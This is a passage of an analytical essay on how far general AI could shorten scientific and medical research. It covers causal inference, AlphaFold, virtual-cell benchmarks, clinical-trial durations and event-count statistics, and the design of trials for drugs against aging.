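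Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than they appear to. Yudkowsky says that the AI would consider the right theory, and titotal replies that it could not establish that theory. Both can be true, as the story shows. After years of work on the first picture, humanity has two leading theories of it. People can choose between them only after seeing the second picture, and they have to make major revisions to the chosen theory after the third. Better reasoning led people to the right idea sooner, but they still had to wait ten years for each picture.

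Current AI systems fall short of ideal reasoning. ARIA, a British agency that funds research, tested them in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). It built five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden laws unlike those on Earth, and let AI agents experiment in them for up to 24 hours. GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Neither model found more than three in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds. These results are the best of three attempts, with no penalty for wrong laws. The simulated experiments did not require waiting for real biological processes, so such delays cannot explain the failures. However, scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, and general AI would by definition do better.

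### Missing causes and growing errors

No improvement in reasoning helps when two explanations predict exactly the same data. Suppose patients with more severe disease have more of a certain protein in their blood. The protein may be causing the disease, or the disease may be raising the protein. Measure both on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, and write the two explanations as equations:

- Protein causes disease: severity = 0.6 × protein + noise
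- Disease raises protein: protein = 0.6 × severity + noise

If all the quantities are normally distributed and the noise has a variance of 0.64 in both cases, the two equations produce identical distributions of data, with a correlation of 0.6. Observing a million more patients would not show which equation is right. But a drug that lowers the protein by one unit reduces severity by 0.6 if the protein is the cause and does nothing if it is a consequence. Researchers therefore have to change the protein level and measure what happens to severity.

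Occasionally, a natural experiment has already occurred. People born with a defective PCSK9 gene had, in effect, a lifelong treatment, and geneticists could study its effects before any drug existed. An AI that searched every genetic database for similar cases would probably find many that people have missed. It would find none where no suitable variant exists or nobody recorded the relevant outcome.

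How far reasoning can replace experiments depends on what people have already recorded, as the history of stomach ulcers shows. Doctors long blamed stress and acid, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium causes most ulcers. No amount of data on patients' diets, worries and acid levels could have identified it. But pathologists had reported spiral bacteria in human stomachs by 1940, and a Greek doctor had treated ulcers with antibiotics since 1958. A reasoner who had read everything might have suspected the bacterium decades earlier and then needed only one good trial to test the idea.

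Chaotic systems, such as the three bodies in Amodei's example, pose a different difficulty, since here the reasoner may know the law perfectly. A simple rule for an insect population is:

Next year's population = 4 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

where *x* is this year's population as a share of the largest possible. Start one calculation at 0.300000 and another at 0.300001, and after about twenty years the two results have nothing to do with each other. The error roughly doubles each year, and intelligence can't supply a more exact starting measurement. Researchers can often avoid the problem by predicting averages. Nobody can foresee which cell in a tumor will become resistant to a drug, but doctors can estimate how often resistance appears and give two drugs together. To find out how often, they first have to treat patients and count.

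In an online discussion of Amodei's essay, readers object that he seems to imagine a million AIs slightly smarter than the best humans for five to ten years, and gives no reason why AI would not become vastly smarter, faster and more numerous. This is a fair criticism of his estimates of how many rounds research will need, since those rest on what brilliant people could do. But a vastly smarter system would face the same two equations and the same doubling errors. Another reader argues, more usefully, that human-like robots could run experiments at least ten times faster than human hands. That would shorten the time spent on handling, but not the time that growth or disease takes.

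### Proteins: a simulation that works

If researchers can calculate what an experiment would show, they don't have to wait for it. The best example is AlphaFold, an AI system from Google's DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks. Biologists need the shape to understand how a protein works and where a drug might attach. To measure it, they usually have to purify the protein, then either crystallize it and examine the crystals with X-rays, or freeze it and use an electron microscope. This could take months or years for one protein. AlphaFold predicts a shape in minutes to hours, and in 2022 DeepMind released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

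AlphaFold does replace experiments with computation, but DeepMind trained it on known protein structures rather than deriving the shapes from the laws of physics. The structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures and had about 170,000 by 2020. AlphaFold also compares related proteins from many species, because two building blocks that change together over evolution often touch each other. Both kinds of data had been accumulating long before DeepMind existed.

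Biologists also had a trustworthy way to check AlphaFold's predictions. Since 1994 they had held a contest, CASP, in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Researchers therefore knew from other people's experiments which predictions to believe. In 2020 AlphaFold's median score was above 90 out of 100, close to the accuracy of the laboratory measurements.

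*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a scenario much like the one Kelly criticized, in which an AI solves protein structure prediction and then orders proteins from laboratories to build molecular factories. AlphaFold has since done much of the first step, but no molecular factories have followed. This doesn't refute the scenario, because AlphaFold is not a general AI, but it suggests that most of the difficulty is in the later steps.

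### Cells: a simulation that mostly does not work yet

A "virtual cell" is a model meant to predict how a cell responds to a change, such as switching off a gene or adding a drug. Biologists usually measure the response by gene expression, which is how active each of the cell's thousands of genes is. A reliable virtual cell would let them try thousands of interventions on a computer and test only the best ones in the laboratory.

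Deep-learning models that predict the effects of disturbing genes have struggled to beat very crude guesses. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven of them. One test used data from leukemia cells in which other researchers had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models were trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the remaining pairs. All of them did substantially worse than a guess that added the effects of the two single genes and used no data on pairs. For genes whose disturbance was not in the training data, no model consistently beat the average of all the other disturbances. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also found that a simple baseline outperformed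 the leading models.

Training on huge collections of undisturbed cells hardly helped, but training on cells that researchers had disturbed did, even when those cells were of another type. This connects the failures to the problem of missing causes, because observations of undisturbed cells seem to contain little information about what happens when researchers intervene.

The large models' poor results may be partly due to how researchers score them. *VCBench* (2026) points out that a simple method can match the overall pattern of gene activity while getting many of the affected genes wrong. Such predictions would be useless to a biologist looking for a target. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, notes that the large models do better on the measures used in some newer comparisons, and says "the jury is still out". That is probably right about how the large models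 rank against simple methods, but nobody claims that they can yet replace the laboratory.

A public contest in 2025 gave similar results. The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, asked teams to predict the effects of turning down particular genes in human embryonic stem cells. More than 300 teams submitted final entries. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports progress in telling the effects of different genes apart, but almost every model had a higher average error across all genes than the baseline. The winning teams combined deep learning with classical statistics.

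The second contest was harder and closer to what biologists need. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that the models had to predict how six cell lines would respond to disturbances, without any earlier data on such responses in those lines. Many human cells do not survive or behave normally outside the body, so a good model would provide answers about them that no laboratory can get directly. Illumina, a maker of DNA sequencing machines, won, and credited both its new algorithm and measured responses from more than 200 cell lines. Illumina profits from such measurements and so has a reason to credit them, but all of the top seven teams used real experiments to find their answers, according to the headline of DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026).

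Researchers are now trying to build a dataset for cells like the one the Protein Data Bank provided for proteins. Biohub (2026), a research organization, has committed $500 million over five years and says that an accurate model will require "orders of magnitude more data than is currently available". General AI might collect this data much faster than biologists collected protein structures, because cell experiments take days or weeks and laboratories can run thousands in parallel. Equipment and money would limit the work more than waiting time.

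Even an excellent model of gene expression would not be enough to predict whether a cell will die or a patient will recover. A biologist would still have to establish how gene expression relates to those outcomes. Turbine, a company that entered the 2025 contest, calls gene expression readings "only a fingerprint" of a cell's internal state in *How did we get a regression model to the top*. A cell is also much simpler than the organ around it, and nobody has a comparable archive of what thousands of drugs do to whole human bodies over many years.

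### Which waits reasoning can remove

Reasoning alone can eliminate experiments whose results follow from what people already know, and experiments whose design could never have answered the question. In the program of eight six-month mouse studies, for example, two might repeat published work, and two others might be too small to give a clear result. An AI that noticed this in advance could drop all four without any new technology.

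Shortening the program further requires a faster substitute for some of the studies. If a two-week test on cells can replace two of the remaining four, the program takes 13 months instead of 24. But researchers can rely on the test only after comparing its results with results in mice for many drugs. If the mouse results already exist, the comparison takes an afternoon. Otherwise, someone has to run at least some of the slow studies first, though every later program can then use the quick test.

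The same rule applies to people, with much longer waits. UK Biobank, for example, has stored blood from about 500,000 volunteers who joined between 2006 and 2010, and has followed their health ever since. An AI could propose a new blood test today and check within days, instead of waiting more than a decade, whether it would have predicted the volunteers' later illnesses. This check would not show that a drug that improves the test result also prevents the illness, because the volunteers never took the drug. The same limit applies to proposed biomarkers of aging.

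## Where the years go in ordinary drug development

Trial registers and approval dates show how long a round of testing in patients typically lasts and how often it fails, which are two unknowns in the formula for rounds.

### From target to approval

The years before human testing have the fewest public records. In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated that this stage takes 5.5 years: one to find molecules that act on the target, one and a half to select the promising ones, two to improve them, and one for safety tests in animals. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* reports a similar median of 5.1 years from a startup's first financing to its first human trial. But that median comes from only nine companies, and their times ranged from less than zero (where the trial came before the financing)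 to more than nine years.

Learning enough about a disease to choose a target can take far longer. *Timelines of translational science* traced approved drugs back to the point where research on their underlying technology took off. From that point, the median time was 29 years to the first clinical trial and 36 years to the first approval. General AI might save the most time here, since some of those years passed only because nobody noticed a possibility. Amodei points out that biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

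Records are better once human trials begin. In 2021, the trade group BIO and two data firms published widely used figures from 9,704 development programs (each one drug for one disease) tracked in the commercial database Biomedtracker between 2011 and 2020. The figures on duration also appear in *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*.

| Stage | Average duration | Programs that move on |
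| --- | --- | --- |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 91% |
| Whole path | 10.5 years | 7.9% |

Phase 2 eliminates the most programs because it is usually the first real test of whether the drug helps patients. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) combined published studies covering six decades and attributed 77% of failures to biology, meaning that the drug did not work, was unsafe or behaved badly in the body. The true share could be higher, because they counted undisclosed reasons as non-biological. They conclude that animal tests predict poorly how drugs will act in people, and several of them belong to groups that oppose animal testing or to firms that sell alternatives. The 77% figure alone doesn't establish their conclusion, since a drug can also fail because the theory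 of the disease was wrong.

Estimates of the overall success rate range from about 7% to 14%, partly because researchers count differently. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Citeline, 2024) gives 6.7% for 10,954 programs in Biomedtracker between 2014 and 2023. In that dataset, a drug tested in ten diseases and approved for one counts as one success and nine failures. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) counts each compound once, up to its first approval, and gives 14.3% for 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) gives 13.8% for more than 21,000 compounds from 2000 to 2015. The researchers used 406,038 trial entries to avoid the small, industry-selected samples of earlier work.

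Durations also vary by year and by disease. According to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026), the median time in clinical development was 10 years in 2025. IQVIA runs trials for drug companies and sells data about them. Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a trade magazine, gives IQVIA's earlier figures as 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024. The increase from 2024 to 2025 must reflect which drugs happened to finish and how companies ran their programs, since human biology did not change. CenterWatch's *Oncology Trials Outpacing Rest of the Field in Complexity and Duration* reports that cancer drugs spend almost 12 years in trials and other drugs almost 8.

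### Inside a trial

The most useful breakdown of a single trial comes from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, a university research group. Applied Clinical Trials' *Applying Pre-Pandemic Benchmarks to Assess Future Speed Strategies* explains that the group studied all 377 new drugs that the FDA's main drug center approved from 2008 to 2018, using FDA documents and trial records. For 2014 to 2018, CenterWatch's *Trend of Longer Trial Timelines is Likely to Continue* reports these averages:

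- Setting up the study took 145 days.
- Running the pivotal trial, the one meant to prove that the drug works, took 854 days.
- Closing the trial around the last patient's last visit took 36 days.

With 1.3 years of regulatory review, this comes to a little over four years.

The 854 days include recruiting patients and watching them. IQVIA's *Therapeutic Areas Driving Clinical Trial Growth* (2026) puts median enrollment at more than 16 months in 2025. If the pivotal trials in the Tufts data took that long to recruit, about a year remained for watching the last patients to join. So only about a quarter of those four years would be unavoidable waiting. This estimate is rough because it combines two datasets from different years.

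*Age of Data at the Time of Publication of Contemporary Clinical Trials* also suggests that following patients is a minor part of the delay. The study measured the time from the midpoint of data collection to publication. The median was 31 months for trials that followed patients for one month and 40 months for trials that followed them for more than a year. Enrollment alone took a median of 26 months, and only a fifth of the trials completed it within a year.

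Much of the remaining time goes to paperwork and to measurements that companies choose to make. FDAnews' *Clinical Trial Startup Process Takes Longer Than 10 Years Ago* (2018) reports that companies needed an average of 31.4 weeks to find hospitals and get a study ready. Start-up work such as negotiating contracts and budgets took 61% of that time. CenterWatch's *Phase 3 Trials Significantly Rising in Complexity, Says CSDD* (2023) reports that the average Phase 3 trial had 25.8 endpoints between 2016 and 2021, up from 19.5 in the previous five years, and that about a quarter of the procedures in Phase 2 and 3 trials served secondary or exploratory purposes.

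Trials had been getting longer. The consulting firm KMR Group measured the time from approval of a trial's plan to its final report. Applied Clinical Trials' *Cycle Time Reduction Remains Elusive* reports that KMR's median for Phase 3 rose from 35.7 months in 2005–07 to 42.9 months in 2012–14. KMR found that longer treatment periods explained part of the increase but left a large part unexplained.

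Time also passes between trials, while a company studies its results, raises money and plans the next phase. The IQVIA Institute found that these gaps grew by three months in 2025. General AI could shorten the analysis and planning without any advances in biology.

### Why better tools did not produce more drugs per dollar

In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues showed that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backward. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Over the same decades, chemists became able to make and test compounds far faster and the cost of reading DNA fell enormously, so faster laboratory work evidently does not guarantee more medicines.

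Scannell and his colleagues suggested several causes: new drugs have to compete with good, cheap old ones, regulators had become more cautious, and companies had hired too many people and relied too much on screening huge numbers of compounds. In 2016 Scannell and Jim Bosley gave more weight to another explanation, that the cells and animals researchers use to choose drugs are poor predictors of what will happen in patients.

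A laboratory test that predicts slightly better which compounds will work in people could help more than faster screening. Suppose a test's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with how well compounds work in people. If researchers screen 1,000 compounds and take the best scorer, it will on average be 1.30 standard deviations better in people than a typical compound. Screening 10,000 raises this to 1.54, while screening only 1,000 with a test whose correlation is 0.5 raises it to 1.62.

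Scannell and Bosley also explain why the tests might get worse over time. Once a good model of a disease has led to good drugs, companies have less reason to keep working on that disease, so they move on to diseases with poor models, such as Alzheimer's.

Eroom's law fits the years up to about 2010 better than the years since. In 2020 Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues reported that the decline it describes had stopped. *The endless frontier?* followed drug projects that began after 1990 in the United States, Europe or Japan, and found that failure rates had recently fallen at every stage except Phase 3, where the change was not statistically significant. Citeline's later figures suggest that failure rates have since risen.

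Some people in the industry doubt that choosing drugs is the main problem. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* describes how Ben Liu, head of the drug developer Formation Bio, offered a promising candidate to a large company and learned that it already had more good drugs than it could afford to develop. Liu's company aims to run trials more efficiently, so he has a business interest in this view. Even if he is right, better predictions would help companies decide which of those drugs to fund.

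### The dispute over one-year trials

Amodei accepts that bureaucracy slows trials, but he argues that much of the delay arises because most therapies barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it does more good than harm. When a drug works very well, the process goes much faster, as it did with the Covid-19 vaccines. He therefore thinks a drug could go from start to finish in about a year.

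Ruxandra Teslo disagrees in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, a 2026 essay for Asimov Press. Teslo has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded a project to make clinical trials faster and cheaper. She was responding to Amodei's February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and quotes Amodei as speculating that trials would take one year. In Patel's published transcript, Patel supposes a year, and Amodei says only that trials will go much faster than usual, but not infinitely fast. The mistake matters little, because Amodei had given the one-year figure in his 2024 essay.

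Teslo's main argument is that a drug's chance of success is separate from how long its trial takes. AI might improve the chance of success by designing better drugs. But the length of the trial depends on recruiting patients, satisfying regulators, shipping supplies and waiting for the disease to develop, and a company's greater confidence in its drug doesn't speed up any of these.

She also expects slow trials to hold back the design of better drugs. Researchers learn from small early trials how a drug behaves in the human body, and AI systems will need much more of this data before they can predict results with near certainty. At present, these systems learn mostly from data on cells and animals.

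Teslo's example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Removing a rat's ovaries causes similar bone loss, and the rat's response to a drug predicts the human response well. She reports that 83.7% of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% for all diseases. Despite this success rate, she counts only two candidates in late-stage trials. She blames the use of fractures as the trial endpoint. Fractures are infrequent even among women at high risk, so a trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 participants for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

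Those enrollment figures are higher than those of some earlier trials. The main trials of zoledronic acid and denosumab, two drugs now in common use, each followed nearly 8,000 women for three years. But those trials compared the drug with a placebo, whereas a new drug may have to beat an existing treatment, which requires more people.

Slow endpoints can also direct research money elsewhere. Teslo cites a 2015 study that compared research on blood cancers and solid tumors. About 92% of blood cancer approvals used quick surrogate endpoints, compared with only about half for solid tumors, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. She presents cancer as a field with relatively quick trials, but Tufts found that cancer drugs took almost 12 years, so a quick endpoint evidently doesn't make the whole program quick.

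A reader replied on Asimov Press that Teslo has not addressed the case Amodei has in mind. If a new drug for a chronic disease left every patient healthy by every available measure within months, nobody would need 15 years of study to see that it worked. Whether this reply is a good one depends on how many patients a trial needs, and how long it must run, as a drug becomes more effective. Statisticians have a formula for this.

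### How many events a trial needs

Many trials compare how often something bad happens, such as a death, a stroke or a fracture. The hazard ratio is the rate of these events among treated patients divided by the rate among untreated patients, so 0.5 means that the drug halves the rate. For a trial with two equal groups:

Events needed = 31.4 ÷ (ln hazard ratio)²

The number 31.4 is 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where the 4 comes from the equal groups. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm if the drug does nothing (the significance level), and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the power).

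A trial of a drug with a hazard ratio of 0.8 needs about 630 events, while one with a ratio of 0.5 needs about 65. To estimate how long those events take to accumulate, suppose 3,000 patients all join on the same day, half get the drug, and untreated patients have events at a rate of 5% a year.

| Hazard ratio | Events needed | Time until they occur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 2,830 | about 60 years |
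| 0.8 | 630 | 5.2 years |
| 0.7 | 247 | 2 years |
| 0.5 | 65 | 7 months |
| 0.3 | 22 | 3 months |

In practice, a company would enroll many more patients or give up rather than run the 60-year trial. The last row is approximate because the formula becomes unreliable with so few events.

These numbers strongly support Amodei's claim that weak drugs make trials slow, but recruitment also limits how short a strong drug's trial can be. If the company enrolls 200 patients a month instead of all 3,000 at once, the trial of the drug with a hazard ratio of 0.5 takes 14 months instead of 7. The trial of the weaker drug, with a ratio of 0.8, takes almost six years instead of 5.2. Recruitment accounts for about half of the stronger drug's trial time, and doubling the enrollment rate would shorten that trial to just under eleven months. A one-year Phase 3 trial is therefore possible for a drug this good,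 but set-up, regulatory review and the earlier phases would add to the total.

The formula also supports Teslo's argument, because it doesn't include the probability that the drug works. A trial needs the same 65 events whether the drug is certain to halve the event rate or has a 10% chance of doing so. The formula also explains why osteoporosis trials stay large despite good drugs. Suppose 0.5% of untreated women break a hip each year. A trial of a drug that halves this rate needs about 5,800 women for three years. If doctors already have such a drug, and a new one must halve the remaining rate, the trial needs about 11,600 women, which is within Teslo's range.

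A drug's chance of success and the length of its trials are separate variables, but a drug with a larger benefit is both more likely to succeed and quicker to test. Better laboratory models could raise the success rate just by weeding out useless drugs, without making the remaining ones more effective. Trials would then take as long as before.

Even then, patients could get a cure sooner, because a higher success rate means fewer attempts. At the Phase 2 success rate of 29%, a company that tested candidates one after another would need 3.5 attempts on average, which would take more than 12 years at 3.6 years each. With a success rate of 80%, it would need 1.25 attempts, or 4.5 years. The real saving would be smaller because companies often test rival drugs in parallel, but Teslo's argument about the length of a single trial doesn't count this saving at all.

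### Late side effects

Even when a drug works very well, its harms take just as long to appear. The drug company Merck tested its osteoporosis drug odanacatib in about 16,000 women. In 2012 the trial's monitoring committee recommended ending the trial early because the drug was working so well. Odanacatib cut hip fractures by almost half. Merck continued to follow many of the women for safety, and the combined data from the trial and follow-up showed 187 strokes among women who took the drug and 137 among those who took the placebo. Merck abandoned odanacatib in 2016.

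The event formula explains the order of these discoveries. The hazard ratio for hip fractures was 0.53, which takes 78 events to detect. For strokes it was 1.37, which takes 317, and Merck had recorded 324. Detecting this stroke risk would have taken about 317 strokes even if the drug had prevented every fracture. With a more effective drug, Merck could have proved the benefit in a shorter trial, but it would have recorded fewer strokes by then. The makers of a more effective drug may therefore know less about its harms when they have proved its benefit.

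With more patients, the strokes could have accumulated sooner, as long as the risk was present from the start. But if a harm takes five years to develop, as some drug-related cancers do, a one-year trial won't reveal it, however many patients enroll. Following 10,000 people for one year gives as many patient-years as following 1,000 people for ten, but only the longer study could detect that harm.

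Society already chooses to accept some of this uncertainty. International guidelines from the 1990s ask for safety data on about 1,500 people before approval of a drug for long-term use, but only 100 of them need to have taken it for a full year. Regulators then rely on monitoring after approval. A drug can therefore reach patients within a few years, before its late side effects are known, but showing that it is safe for decades of use takes longer. People would reasonably accept more of this risk with a cure for a fatal cancer than with a pill for healthy 40-year-olds, which is one reason drugs against aging are harder to test.

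### What past averages can't show

Existing records give some evidence that strong drugs move through development faster. The FDA gives "breakthrough" status to drugs whose early results suggest a substantial improvement over existing treatments. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that these drugs finish clinical development about 1.3 years sooner. Drugs with accelerated approval finish about three years sooner, but that program allows surrogate endpoints, which may explain more of the time saved than the strength of the drugs does.

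*Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* found a similarly modest difference among drugs for rare diseases. Those with breakthrough or fast-track status took a median of 7.2 years, and the 19 without either took 8.2. This one-year difference is far smaller than the event formula implies for a very strong drug. But few breakthrough drugs come close to a cure, and much of their development time is spent on set-up, recruitment and the gaps between trials, which breakthrough status does little to shorten.

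These averages are therefore a poor guide to how long an excellent drug would take if companies and regulators hurried. They come mostly from drugs with moderate effects, tested by companies that wait for one result before paying for the next trial. They are also out of date by the time anyone calculates them, because a drug approved in 2025 after ten years in trials began them in 2015. And duration figures often cover only approved drugs, so they leave out the years companies spent on drugs that failed.

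The rules could also change. Teslo recommends Australia's system, in which most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the company notifies the regulator. People in the industry told her that trials there start dosing patients about twice as fast as in the United States. Amodei also wants faster approvals, and told Patel he worries that AI will discover drugs so quickly that "the pipeline will get jammed up".

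Past averages can't show how bad that jam would be, because they come from a system with today's number of candidates. At 2011 to 2020 success rates, companies start about 1.9 Phase 3 programs for every drug approved. If AI made every Phase 3 program succeed and multiplied approvals by ten, companies would need to run about five times as many programs as today. If the drugs were no stronger than today's, those programs would need about five times as many patients, and recruitment is already slow. But a trial of a drug that halves the event rate needs only about an eighth as many patients as an equally long trial of one that cuts it by a fifth. If the new drugs were that much stronger, companies could prove benefit in all those programs with fewer patients than they recruit now, though they would still need enough patients to detect rare harms.

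## Why drugs against aging are the slowest to test

A drug against aging may take as long to show its benefit as its harm, whereas in the odanacatib trial the benefit appeared years before the harm. Teslo calls aging the most extreme case of a slow endpoint, because proving an effect on deaths or on lasting health would require following large numbers of people for decades. She thinks the size of such trials has kept investors away. Whether a trial needs decades depends on what the drug does to the body.

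### Slower aging and younger bodies

In rich countries, about 2% of 70-year-olds die within a year. The risk roughly doubles with every eight years of adult life, a pattern the actuary Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825, so it reaches about 4% at 78 and 8% at 86. A treatment could lower these risks either by making the body younger, which is called rejuvenation, or by only slowing its aging from then on.

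Suppose a rejuvenating treatment gives 70-year-olds the mortality of 62-year-olds. Their risk of death halves immediately, and by the event formula a trial needs 65 deaths to detect that. If 2,000 people get the treatment and 2,000 get a placebo, about 20 people in the treatment group and 40 in the placebo group die in the first year, so the trial reaches 65 deaths after roughly 13 months.

Now suppose a different treatment halves the pace of aging, so that mortality doubles every 16 years instead of every eight. After *t* years of treatment:

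Hazard ratio = 2^(t/16) ÷ 2^(t/8) = 2^(−t/16)

The hazard ratio is 0.96 after one year, 0.81 after five, and 0.5 only after 16. It averages about 0.9 over the first five years, and a trial needs about 2,800 deaths to detect a ratio of that size. Only about 450 of the 4,000 volunteers would die in that time, so a five-year trial would need more than 20,000 people.

If the trial keeps its 4,000 volunteers but runs longer, more deaths occur and the difference between the groups grows. The times below are illustrative calculations from the same formula and mortality rates, not trial results.

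| Treatment | Age at start | Time until 4,000 volunteers show the benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halves mortality at once | 70 | 13 months |
| Halves the pace of aging | 70 | about 8½ years |
| Slows the pace of aging by a fifth | 70 | more than 14 years |
| Halves the pace of aging | 50 | about 13 years |

The first two treatments would extend a 70-year-old's life by similar amounts. Half of the untreated group would still be alive after 16 years, half of the slowed group after 21, and half of the rejuvenated group after 22 and a half. Yet proving that the treatment works would take 13 months for rejuvenation and more than eight years for slowed aging. Teslo's estimate of "decades" is therefore right for a modest drug that people start in middle age, but much too long for a strong rejuvenating one.

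Real trials would take somewhat longer than these figures, since people who volunteer are usually healthier than average and some stop taking the pills. A 13-month trial would also not show how long the benefit lasts. It would not prove rejuvenation either, because a drug that only prevented heart attacks and cancers could also halve mortality.

### Mice, worms and monkeys

Researchers can avoid much of the wait by testing drugs in animals that age faster. The most careful program of this kind is the Interventions Testing Program, which the US National Institute on Aging funds. Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller (2026) describe how it works in *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*. Each year, the program invites scientists to propose substances, and three laboratories feed the chosen ones to genetically varied mice of both sexes. The laboratories use enough mice to have an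 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in lifespan, even if one laboratory produces no data. The program publishes every result, including the failures.

Fourteen drugs or combinations have lengthened the lives of mice of at least one sex. Rapamycin, which doctors give to transplant patients to prevent rejection, raised median lifespan by 23% in males and 26% in females. Combined with the diabetes drug acarbose, it raised median lifespan by 29% in males, the largest gain so far. Nine of the fourteen worked only in males, and nobody knows why. About 80% of these mice die of cancer, so a drug might lengthen their lives just by preventing tumors. Rapamycin evidently does more than that, since it also reduced age-related damage in the heart, liver and tendons.

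A lifespan study takes three to four years from the birth of the mice and costs $100,000 to $300,000. Most substances fail. Austad and colleagues put the success rate at about 15% for the first dose tested, while *Dynamics of genetic and somatic trade-offs in ageing and mortality* reports positive effects for about a quarter of 62 drugs. With a budget of $100 million to $300 million, a general AI could test a thousand substances at the same time, if it could find enough mice and laboratories. The results would still take three to four years, and a second round would take just as long.

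Testing drugs on mice that are already old could shorten these studies. Rapamycin works about as well when mice first receive it at 20 months, roughly equivalent to age 60 in people, as when they start younger. A laboratory that kept a stock of old mice could therefore finish a study in 16 to 28 months. But starting late can change the result. Canagliflozin, another diabetes drug, had no significant effect on the lifespan of females that took it throughout adult life, and it shortened the lives of females that started at 16 months.

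Worms age about 50 times faster than mice, and one project has proposed testing a million treatments on worms in a few years for less than $5 million. It is hard to know which results would carry over. Researchers have reported that metformin, the most common diabetes drug, lengthens the lives of worms and mice, but the Interventions Testing Program could not reproduce the effect in mice when it gave metformin alone. Worms also lack many of the hormone circuits through which drugs act in mammals.

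Monkeys are closer to people, but studies of their aging take longer. Two American groups studied low-calorie diets in rhesus macaques from 1987 to 2017 and still couldn't say whether eating less slows aging in primates. The diet lengthened life in one study but not the other, probably because the control animals in the two studies differed in diet and weight.

### Pills for old dogs

Pet dogs are a useful compromise, since they live in human homes, see doctors regularly and get many of the same diseases as people in old age. The company Loyal is testing LOY-002, a daily pill meant to correct the high insulin levels that many dogs develop with age. ConsumerAffairs' *A pill to help dogs live longer moves closer to FDA approval* reports that the drug's trial, STAY, has finished enrolling more than 1,300 dogs at 70 veterinary practices. The dogs receive the pill or a placebo for up to four years,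 and neither owners nor investigators know which one a dog is getting. By the rough rule of seven dog years to one human year, that is like following people for up to 28 years.

The trial has not yet produced final results on lifespan, according to Infobae's *La pastilla que promete extender la vida de los perros* (2026), but Loyal may be able to sell the pill before it does. For some animal drugs, the FDA grants conditional approval if the company shows that the drug is safe and reasonably likely to work. The approval lasts a year, and the company can renew it for up to five years in total while it gathers full proof. The FDA has accepted Loyal's evidence on both points but still has to review the manufacturing. In September 2026 Loyal announced that its two other drugs, both for large dogs, had also met the standard of being reasonably likely to work.

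A second dog trial, TRIAD, is testing rapamycin, with lifespan as its main endpoint. Austad and colleagues say it has an 80% chance of detecting a 9% change in lifespan. They also call dogs an underused model, though Kaeberlein, one of Austad's two co-authors, works at the Dog Aging Institute and so isn't neutral on that point. Still, the two dog trials should show within a few years whether any drug lengthens the lives of large animals outside a laboratory, which no mouse study can show.

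### Trials in people

The best-known human trial of a drug against aging has not started. TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin) would follow 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years, according to MedPath's summary of a report by the American broadcaster NPR. Nir Barzilai, a physician at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York, has led the effort for more than a decade.

TAME's designers shorten the wait by counting diseases as well as deaths. According to the notes for a podcast by the physician Peter Attia, the main outcome is a cluster of heart disease, cancer, cognitive disease and death. Suppose that 2% of the volunteers die each year and 6% have any one of these events for the first time. In six years, 3,000 people would then have about 340 deaths or about 900 first events. The trial could detect a hazard ratio of 0.74 or lower by counting only deaths, but counting first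 events would let it detect a much smaller effect, a ratio of 0.83 or lower. However, a drug could lower the total by preventing just one disease, without affecting aging in general.

A lack of funding has delayed the TAME trial of metformin for longer than it would take to run. The trial would cost an estimated $30 million to $70 million. Metformin's patent expired long ago, so no company would profit from a good result. Fight Aging!'s *Discussing the State of the TAME Clinical Trial, Metformin to Slow Aging* (2022) quotes a report that the US National Institutes of Health offered only about $9 million, for choosing biomarkers. The sponsor is a charity, the American Federation for Aging Research, whose page *The TAME Trial* says the design is ready and donors are needed.

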